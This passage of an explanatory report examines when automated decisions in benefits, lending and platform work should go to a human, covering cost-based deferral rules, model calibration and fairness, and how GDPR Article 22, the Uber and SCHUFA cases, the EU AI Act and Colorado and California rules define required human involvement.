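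The assumptions also make review look better than it would be, since no real caseworker corrects every mistake. The result depends even more on how much harm remains after review. If four-fifths remained instead of one-fifth, review would cost $2.73 million at the higher stakes even if half of those wronged appealed, and caseworkers should decide every case in advance.

American constitutional law uses much the same factors without putting numbers on them. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether the government had to hold an evidentiary hearing before it stopped a worker's disability benefits. The court considered the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken loss and the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. These correspond roughly to L, p − q and c, although the court was choosing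 between two human procedures.

The court decided that a hearing afterwards was enough. Eldridge would get full back pay if he won, and such cases usually depended on medical reports, not on whether a witness was telling the truth. Yet a final decision took more than a year, and the court accepted that the hardship might be significant. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) it had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because a claimant with no other income might have nothing to live on while waiting, a harm that back pay does much less to repair.

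### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

So far the agency has treated all its cases alike. Suppose instead that 8,000 are straightforward and the software gets 1% of them wrong, while 2,000 are difficult and it gets 26% of them wrong. The total is still 600 mistakes, but the agency can now pay for people only where they are likely to help.

The classic rule for doing so comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes its logic as comparing the expected loss from the machine's answer with a fixed cost of withholding that answer. If the machine is 90% confident, and its confidence is accurate, acting on its answer risks a tenth of L. A person who never errs costs only c. The machine should therefore pass on the case when its confidence is below

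1 − c/L

If human review costs $30 a case, the required confidence for the machine to decide alone is 97% when a mistake costs $1,000 and 99.4% when it costs $5,000. Applying this rule requires only an estimate of whether the machine's chance of being right is above the threshold, not the exact figure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a system that needs 80% confidence, where true figures of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

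Real caseworkers make mistakes, which makes deferring to them less attractive. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* derives the adjusted rule, which in the notation used here is to defer when confidence is below 1 − q − c/L. This is the basic rule applied to one case at a time. If caseworkers get 4% of cases wrong, the required confidence falls to 93% at the lower stakes and 95.4% at the higher.

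The agency's software is right in 99% of the straightforward cases and 74% of the awkward ones, so it should decide the straightforward cases and pass the awkward ones to a person, whether a mistake costs $1,000 or $5,000. The total cost would be $220,000 at the lower figure and $860,000 at the higher, much less than under any arrangement in the table.

### Learning where people are better

Those savings depend on caseworkers being as reliable in awkward cases as they are in general, which they probably aren't. Suppose they get 1% of the straightforward cases wrong and 16% of the awkward ones, which still averages 4%. At the higher stakes, deferral would then cost $2.06 million. Compared with having caseworkers decide everything, it would prevent no mistakes and save only the $240,000 the agency would have paid them for the straightforward cases.

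People and software often get the same cases wrong, sometimes for the same reason. If someone's file gives the wrong date for an injury, a caseworker who reads only the file will repeat the software's mistake. The threshold should depend on how much better people do than the software on the cases they receive, and their average record can be a poor guide to that.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) builds this idea into the system's training, a method it calls learning to defer. Its example is a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising one unpigmented form. Chow's rule would pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the program should decide despite its low confidence. The paper proves that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

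*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows why it can help to train the prediction and the deferral together. Suppose an expert judges one group of cases perfectly, and a program is too simple to learn both that group and a second one. Trained alone, the program will fit both groups badly, but if it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the first group to the expert and fit the second. When there are no extra penalties, the paper's rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right. Training requires a record of the expert's past decisions.

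More elaborate methods are not always worth using. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested several on forecasts of whether the Columbia River would be dangerously warm for salmon. A missed warm day cost 100 times as much as an expert review, and a false alarm cost three times as much as a review. If the reviewer made no mistakes, a forecast of safe water was worth checking when its chance of being wrong exceeded 1%, and a forecast of warm water when that chance exceeded 33%. A bank would likewise need different thresholds for refusals and approvals.

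A model that combined six kinds of warning sign was slightly better than confidence alone at spotting likely errors. But Chow's rule had a lower total loss, equivalent to 0.42 reviews a day against 0.57, and it sent fewer days to the expert. This suggests that a deployer should try the simple rule before buying something complicated, but the loss ratios were illustrative and the test covered only one river, so it doesn't show that Chow's rule is generally best.

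### Confidence and queues

All these rules need the machine's confidence to be well calibrated, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost. An overconfident system keeps cases it should pass to a person, and an underconfident one wastes people's time on cases it should have decided itself.

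They also tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan. Judging by how readily the models passed cases on, they were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low in one set of loan cases and 27 points too high in one set of online comments. Newer models have since replaced these and may be better calibrated.

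Training one model to weigh the costs step by step made its choices almost perfect when the prompt stated how reliable its prediction was. Without that information, it chose correctly about 84% of the time. The calculation was easy to teach, but estimating the prediction's reliability was hard.

Live systems have trouble learning which cases to defer to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* models a system that gets feedback on its accuracy only when an expert checks a case. If a few lucky results make it overconfident about one type of case, it stops sending those cases to the expert and so gets no feedback that could correct the error. The paper proposes using a pessimistic estimate of the system's accuracy on types of case that experts have rarely checked, so that more of them go to an expert at the start.

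In the same model, the confidence required for a case to skip review also changes with the backlog, and when the queue is full, no more cases can go to the experts. This is efficient, but the agency might give one claimant a caseworker on a quiet day and leave another with an identical case to the software on a busy day. A law that guarantees a human decision rules this out, and the agency then has to hire more staff or accept longer waits.

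### Who ends up in the doubtful pile

A classifier's confidence can also be less reliable for some groups of people than for others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers that withheld their least confident answers on five datasets. Average accuracy on the remaining answers rose every time, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less than for other groups, or fell. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

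The classifiers were often confident and wrong about the worst-served group. In chest X-rays, for example, a model can learn to associate fluid around the lungs with the tubes doctors use to treat it, and so miss patients who have the fluid but no tube yet. These patients most need a doctor to look at their X-rays, but a model that is confident in its wrong answer won't refer them to one. Training the models to be equally accurate across groups largely fixed the problem, but this required knowing which group each training example belonged to.

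*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raises concerns about the people for whom a system's predictions are uncertain. It compares two ways of handling these predictions when a person makes every final decision. In selective abstention, the system hides an uncertain prediction and the person decides unaided. In selective friction, the system shows the prediction with a yellow flag marking it as uncertain. The paper's examples are consumer credit and the risk of reoffending.

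Lenders often have thinner or noisier records on applicants from groups they have historically excluded, so abstention would send more of those applicants to unaided officers. These applicants would wait longer, and their loans would depend more on which officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination (a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage) under Britain's Equality Act 2010. The lender could defend abstention as a proportionate way to reduce mistakes, but it would have to explain why it hadn't recalibrated the model, set different thresholds for different groups or used friction instead.

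They consider friction easier to defend because everyone goes through the same process and the officer keeps the prediction. But an officer may see a favourable prediction with a yellow flag and refuse the loan anyway. If officers did this more often to some groups, the warning would harm people it was meant to protect. The paper is a legal analysis with hypothetical cases, so it leaves open whether friction improves decisions. Friction also saves no labour, since an officer still decides every case.

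In their argument, an unaided human decision may be a disadvantage, but someone who gives v a high value would see it as a benefit that excluded groups receive more often. Both can be right about different offices, since an hour with an officer who has time to listen is worth having, but a hurried decision after three weeks in a queue may not be.

### Who chooses L and v

Amira and her bank could both do this calculation correctly and still disagree about whether a person should decide her application. Suppose the bank's officers make two fewer mistakes per hundred applications than its software and cost £30 per application, so that the threshold is £1,500. Wrongly refusing Amira costs the bank £400 in lost profit, which is below the threshold, but it costs her £8,000 in lost work, which is above it.

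*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends defining the loss with "business, control, and risk owners". That makes sense for misread invoices, where the company bears most of the loss. For loans, it leaves out the applicant, who has the most to lose. A law requiring a human decision can make up for this, because it stops the bank from acting on its own definition of the loss. Making the bank compensate people it wrongly refused would also make up for it, but the bank rarely finds out who they were.

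Adding up losses also ignores how they are distributed. A thousand people losing $5 each count the same as one person losing $5,000, and the total is the same even if one group bears most of the mistakes every year. The agency could give more weight to losses that fall on poor or vulnerable claimants, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

Putting a number on v is harder still. An agency that leaves it out has in effect set it at zero, usually without saying so. Claimants would choose different figures, and some would choose a negative one because they would rather not explain their troubles to an official. People who believe that only citizens may convict a citizen would refuse to name a figure.

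The agency still has to decide who gets a caseworker, and any choice implies a range of values for L and v. If it publishes the figures it used, claimants can at least argue that $1,000 is too little for a winter without full payments.

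## When do European and British laws require a person?

Legislators can set the threshold instead of leaving it to Amira's bank. In Europe, they have done so by describing the decisions that software may not make alone, rather than by calculation. The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but in February 2026 replaced it with rules that allow most automated decisions.

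### From a French law to Article 22

FPF traces the rule to the first French data protection law, which was enacted in January 1978. The final text appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). When a decision involved judging someone's behaviour, a court could not base it on an automated profile of the person at all. Public authorities and companies could use a profile, but not as their only basis, so a benefits official could rely partly on a computer's profile of a claimant. The law also gave people a right to know and challenge the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

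Unlike the French rule, the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 took into account how much was at stake. Its Article 15, which the legal information service Better Regulation reproduces, applied only to decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected the person. The processing also had to be intended to evaluate something about the person, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

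The directive had stricter rules for refusals than for approvals. When someone asked for a contract, software could approve the request on its own, but if it refused, the deployer needed suitable measures to protect the applicant's interests. Amira's bank could have approved her loan automatically without further precautions, but would have needed such measures to refuse it automatically.

Article 22 dropped this distinction and added an exception for people who give explicit consent. It also applies directly throughout the EU, whereas the directive took effect through national laws that could differ.

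### The four conditions

Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. It applies only when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on the system's output, that output comes from automated processing, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted the word broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) in Case C‑634/21* (2023), the word covers many kinds of act that can affect a person, and can include the result of a calculation. A deployer therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by calling an automated step preparatory.

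"Solely" is the easiest condition for deployers to try to avoid, because they can add an officer to the process. The officer needs real influence over the outcome, and regulators have developed tests for that. But the condition still leaves a large gap in protection. If Amira's officer reads her file properly and then follows a misleading score, Article 22 does not protect her, even though the software may have caused the refusal.

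Automated processing does not have to involve artificial intelligence. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that the system's label is irrelevant, so a simple formula in a spreadsheet could qualify. The legal provision covers decisions based on automated processing "including profiling", which means using personal data to evaluate someone's work, finances, health, reliability or similar characteristics. That wording suggests a decision made without profiling can count too, such as a speeding fine that a computer issues directly from a camera reading.

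A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by ending a benefit. Other effects count only if they are similarly significant. The GDPR sets no minimum sum or duration, but recital 71, part of its explanatory preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. If Amira lived in France and applied to her bank for credit online, an automatic refusal would fit the first example almost exactly.

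The court counts three conditions because it treats "based solely on automated processing" as one. Separating "solely" from "automated processing" shows more clearly where deployers and regulators disagree. Few deployers deny using software. They are more likely to say that a person was involved, that somebody else made the decision, or that the effect was too small to matter.

### When software may decide anyway

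Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU held that it contains a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. This matters because many people would never object. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable protections, and the court held that these must include at least the same three rights.

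Article 22 therefore requires a person to make the decision in the first place unless an exception applies, in which case human review on request is enough. The difference may matter a great deal to a loan applicant, but which one she gets depends less on the size of her loan than on the bank's legal justification for using software.

The obvious exception for a lender is the contract exception, which applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. An online lender that promises an answer within a minute can argue that it could not operate if officers read every application. That argument would be harder for Amira's bank to make because it already employs loan officers. The bank could instead rely on consent, but the GDPR requires consent to be free, and Amira has little freedom if the bank will not consider her without it.

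The rules are stricter for special-category data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. Even if one of the three exceptions applies, software may base its decision on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to its use or a law permits that use for reasons of substantial public interest. The deployer also needs suitable safeguards.

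This complicates Huq's suggestion that the bank add a field for injuries to its software. Information about a broken wrist is health data, so the bank would need the applicant's explicit consent before the software could use it to decide without a person. She would probably consent, since the information helps her. But a cautious bank might leave the field out or send every injured applicant to an officer.

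The deployer must also tell people that it makes automated decisions of this kind, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Otherwise, someone who is refused may not know that no person saw the application.

### A score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA gives lenders and other businesses scores that predict whether people will repay. It produces them by comparing each person with others with similar characteristics. In the case that reached the Court of Justice, a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not disclose which factors it had used or how much weight they carried, because it regarded these as trade secrets.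 It also said that its customers made the decisions.

If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but would not have been the decision-maker, and lenders generally don't know how the agency reaches its scores. The CJEU thought this would leave a gap in people's protection and make Article 22 easy to circumvent.

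The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another business draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. On those facts, the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

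The judgment changes when a person has to be involved. An officer who considers the file properly can take the decision outside Article 22 if the decision is the lender's refusal, but not if it is the score, because nobody judged OQ's case before SCHUFA's software scored her. SCHUFA must then find an exception. The contract exception fits badly, since OQ might have made a contract with the lender, not with SCHUFA. The German court therefore looked to German legislation, but it doubted whether that was enough, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores and does not mention their creation.

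The judgment is less clear about how strongly a lender must draw on the score, and it sets no percentage. Suppose one bank refuses 97 out of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another has officers study the files and refuses 60. The first bank's practice resembles the facts of the case, but the second's is much harder to classify. A credit agency's own legal duties depend on how its customers use its scores, which the agency may find difficult to know.

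It is also unclear how far the court's reasoning applies to a bank that produces its own scores. If the officer at Amira's bank followed the software almost every time, the software's score would determine her application, as SCHUFA's determined OQ's. But the bank would hold both the score and the information behind it, so one of the court's main reasons for treating the score separately would not apply. Amira might do better to argue that the officer had no real influence.

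Regulators and courts have continued to apply Article 22 to credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores two months later. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting sites.

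### The fine on Uber

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software to watch for fraud and low customer ratings among its drivers. The Dutch data protection authority found that the software then deactivated drivers' accounts without any human involvement. In August 2026, the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for this and for not giving drivers enough information about it.

Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems flagged drivers for suspected fraud, for example for taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Both findings require a judgment about motive. A driver might take a detour because a road is closed or the passenger asked for it, and a person who contacted the driver could find out.

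*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, distinguishes two practices at Uber. The company's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud, while low customer ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

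The regulators considered the effect significant because a driver with a blocked account could no longer accept rides or earn money through Uber. The case is similar to the GDPR's own example of automated recruitment, except that Uber's software stopped drivers from doing work they already had instead of stopping applicants from getting work. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first, a standard that a good appeals process would not have met.

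Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings, which contradicts the authority. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) reports that the company also said it abandoned the policies years ago.

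Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, it still has to defend the temporary ones, and their length affects whether they were significant. Losing access for an hour on a quiet morning is a minor nuisance, but losing it for a weekend could leave a driver unable to pay for the car. When software suspends a driver before the investigation, nobody can tell at that point how long the driver will be out of work. A platform that wants to argue that its suspensions are too short to be significant would therefore need to make sure they stay short.

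Uber could also point out that people chose its rules, much as a person has already made the decision in the ICO's example of rejecting applicants who have no right to work. But that example depends on a yes-or-no answer about immigration status. A minimum customer rating evaluates how well someone does the job, and a detour has to be interpreted before anyone can call it fraud.

The company argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and suspensions for suspected fraud, and the Dutch authority has not published a total. A small total would be a good reason to reduce the fine, but it would not make the decisions lawful, because Article 22 protects each person regardless of how many are affected.

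The authority also did not calculate the fine from the number of drivers. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. The authority's summary does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers, so readers cannot tell from it how much was for the missing human involvement.

Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated 8 October 2026, records that there was still no final judicial decision. Close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines has been overturned or is under challenge, according to an analysis that PPC Land cites. The case is good evidence of how regulators read Article 22, but the courts may disagree with them on the facts, the law or the amount of the fine.

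### A stricter rule for platform workers

Article 10 of the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule covers self-employed drivers and couriers as well as employees.

This removes most of the arguments in the Uber case. A platform cannot rely on the worker's consent, the needs of the contract, or the fact that a suspension was brief. Software may still flag a suspicious trip, but a person has to decide what to do about it. The people who oversee these systems must also have the competence, training and authority to override them.

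The drawback is that a platform needs someone available whenever it may have to act. If passengers report at 3 a.m. that a driver is threatening them, software cannot suspend the driver's account while the staff are asleep. A large platform can afford a night shift more easily than a small one. The rule also applies equally to an hour's suspension and to dismissal, which makes it easy to check but uses reviewers' time on minor cases.

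Article 11 also requires the platform to give written reasons for restricting, suspending or terminating an account by the day the decision takes effect. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. Together, the two articles provide both an initial human decision and a human review, while Article 22 often provides only one.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In August, IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) described that work as still under way. A directive binds governments, and a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national legislation is in place. A driver in a country that missed the deadline must therefore still rely mainly on Article 22 and any existing national rules.

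### Britain's change of default

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted the current rules as Articles 22A to 22D of the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. A deployer no longer needs one of the three EU exceptions for most significant decisions. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and it must provide safeguards.

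Those safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. The change may be smaller than it sounds for Amira, because a French bank that qualified for the contract exception could also refuse an applicant automatically and offer human review afterwards. The difference is greater where no exception is available. Under the British rules, a ride-hailing company with the safeguards in place could let software suspend a driver for suspected fraud before anyone had looked at the case.

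British law therefore relies more on people asking for help. It requires a way to reach a person but does not itself set a deadline for doing so, and as with the disability payments, help may come too late to undo the harm. For example, a driver suspended on Friday and reinstated on Monday has already lost the weekend's fares.

Tighter limits remain for special-category data. If a significant decision uses such data even in part, software may make it alone only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If the bank's software took Amira's wrist into account, these limits would apply to her application in Britain too.

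Software may not make a significant decision alone if the organisation relies even partly on a new legal basis for using personal data, called recognised legitimate interests. This basis lets organisations use the data for listed purposes, including preventing crime, without weighing those purposes against the person's interests each time. Two companies could therefore run identical fraud checks, but only one would need a person to decide, because they had justified their use of the data differently. This is an odd place to put a threshold, since a driver suspended for suspected fraud loses the same income either way.

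The British text also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. This means looking at the lender's whole process, whereas in SCHUFA the Court of Justice treated the score itself as a decision. British courts may take that judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

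Ministers can adjust the threshold by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approve. They may specify what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions have a similarly significant effect. A government could use this power to put every account suspension over the threshold, or to exclude short suspensions. It can also add safeguards by regulation, but it cannot amend the basic list of safeguards this way.

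### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed a smaller change to EU law in November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. According to PPC Land, the new text would state that a deployer can use a solely automated decision even if a person could make it instead.

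That would make it easier for Amira's bank to show that its automated decision was "necessary". At present she can argue that the bank didn't need to let software decide, because its loan officers could have done so. Under the proposal, that argument would fail, but the bank would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract, or rely on another exception.

PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under this text. That might be true if Uber could have shown that suspending suspected fraudsters was necessary for its contracts with drivers. But the regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about what its software did, and a looser rule on when a person must decide would not change that finding.

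The amendment was still a proposal in August 2026, so Article 22 applied in its original form. A separate bill from the same package became law that summer, but it changed the EU's AI Act.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the systems that organisations use, whereas Article 22 regulates individual decisions. Among the systems the AI Act permits, those it classes as high-risk are subject to the strictest duties. These include many used to recruit or manage workers, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for public benefits.

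Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide each case. In Baum and Laux's terms, it calls for corrective involvement, while the Platform Work Directive calls for constitutive involvement because a person must decide every suspension. The main exception in Article 14 is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for some police, migration and border uses.

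The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment from the Digital Omnibus package took effect less than a week earlier and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have their own safety rules.

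When the duties do apply, they will add to Article 22 without replacing it. A bank might satisfy Article 14 by appointing a well-trained supervisor who watches its lending software, checks its error rates and can switch it off at any moment. But if the software refused an applicant and the supervisor never considered her case, the refusal would still be an automated decision, and the bank would need an exception under Article 22.

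## How do American and Canadian rules define a consequential decision?

Under Article 22, a bank and an applicant it refused can dispute whether the decision was solely automated and whether its effects were significant enough. North American rules settle more of these questions in advance. Colorado and California list the areas in which decisions count as consequential, while Canada's federal government scores each of its automated systems using a questionnaire. Several American states also allow only a clinician to refuse medical care.

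### Colorado's list of domains

Colorado's first attempt, the AI Act it passed in 2024, never took effect. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes it as the first comprehensive state law to require developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes, assess each system's impact, and let people appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, President Trump criticised the act in an executive order in December 2025, an AI developer challenged it in court the following April, and the Justice Department joined the challenge.

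Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new act drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Davis Polk, another law firm, says the act focuses on transparency and disclosure when automated technology contributes to an adverse outcome.

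Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It lists seven domains: education, employment, buying or renting a home, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A decision about someone's access to one of these, or eligibility for it, is consequential even if the sum is small. A difference in price counts only if it is likely to limit or effectively deny access. If Amira lived in Denver, her loan would fall under financial and lending services, as would a store credit card.

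A list like this is easy to apply, but the wording of a definition can exclude a whole group of people. Colorado's employment domain covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so self-employed Uber drivers would fall outside it. The act also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. Most of its provisions do not apply to hospitals and health insurers covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make decisions about employment. The act therefore leaves out many of the most serious health decisions, even though it lists health care as a domain.

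### A score that somebody saw

The act covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The act can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision. Unlike Article 22, it would protect Amira if an officer read her file properly but followed a misleading score.

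It is hard to tell from outside whether a score affected an officer's decision. The Colorado attorney general's October draft of the rules would therefore presume that the software had materially influenced the decision if the decision-maker had looked at an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A well-trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software would trigger it, so employers would have less reason to pay for careful review.

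The statistical point is right, because an officer and a program that each judge nine cases in ten correctly, with unrelated mistakes, will agree 82% of the time without either influencing the other. It is still reasonable to make the bank produce the evidence, since the bank can see what else the officer read and the applicant cannot. The requirement is especially reasonable because the main consequence of failing to rebut the presumption is a duty to inform the applicant and offer a review.

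The attorney general kept a presumption in the rules adopted on 19 November. A recruiting newsletter, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), quotes the rules' example of a manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score. The employer can probably rebut it with evidence that the manager analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to disagree. An employer whose manager simply hires the top name on the software's list has no such evidence. Past decisions that went against the software also help an employer, which gives employers a reason to overrule it occasionally just for the record.

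### Review where it is commercially reasonable

Colorado's act does not require a person to make the decision before it takes effect. The deployer must give notice that it uses the technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The affected person can then ask for the data behind the decision, correct factual mistakes, and request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

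Under the act, the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the system's output, and not default to that output. But the act does not explain when such a review is commercially reasonable. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed weighing the size and reversibility of the harm, and the value of looking at the evidence, against the cost of the review, the deployer's size and the supply of qualified reviewers.

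These are close to the quantities in the threshold calculation, but the draft gave no formula for combining them. It presumed that review was reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. A deployer could rebut this by showing that review was technically or financially impossible, or could not change the outcome. The deployer's size and capacity also counted, so two tenants with the same complaint could have different rights depending on the size of their landlords.

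The August draft also allowed very different kinds of review. In one example, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease for rule violations, although an investigation had cleared her of them, and the reviewer must consider her evidence. In another, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer need only check that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the limit, without reassessing her application.

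Businesses and consumer groups disagreed about how much the rules should demand. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, warned that treating routine matters the same way as hiring rejections would spread reviewers too thinly and leave less time for people who had suffered real harm. One of the August examples shows the scale of the problem: an employer's software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the other 77 must all receive a notice. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups asked for more time to comply at the October hearing. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups urged stronger rules.

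Staney reported on 3 December that the adopted rules were still not final. They give deployers 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review, and they forbid AI from assisting with it. A court order prevents enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on xAI's challenge to the law.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 deployers will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in 2026–27, assuming it would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time. An applicant refused by a bank has no right to sue under the act, so whether she gets a review may depend on whether the department has time to pursue the bank.

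### California's narrower definition

California's privacy regulations also list domains, and businesses must comply with their rules on automated decisions from the same day as Colorado's act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two in *A view from DC*. Both cover finance, housing, education, employment and health care, but California leaves out insurance and public benefits. California also covers only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, whereas Colorado's act applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits.

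The rules differ more in how much a person has to do. California's rules apply only when software replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the software's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

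The California Privacy Protection Agency originally proposed rules much closer to Colorado's. Its November 2024 draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, meaning that a person used its output as a key factor. That would have included software that ranked job applicants, even if a recruiter studied every application but relied heavily on the ranking. After businesses objected, the agency dropped those words in 2025. It also removed insurance, criminal justice and access to essential goods from the list of significant decisions.

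The final definition would still cover some employers who think they use software only to support decisions. A manager who only glances at the candidates the software has marked red, as in the ICO's case study, has not analysed the output or any other information about them, so California would treat their rejections as decisions made without human involvement. But the employer is the first to judge whether its process passes the test, and California has no presumption like Colorado's that would make it produce evidence.

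California's approach therefore gives businesses a stronger reason to employ a competent reviewer, because doing so can exempt the system from the rules. But if the system is exempt and the reviewer makes a mistake, the person affected loses the rights the rules provide. In Colorado, a person wrongly refused by a careful human reviewer may still be able to ask someone else to reconsider the decision.

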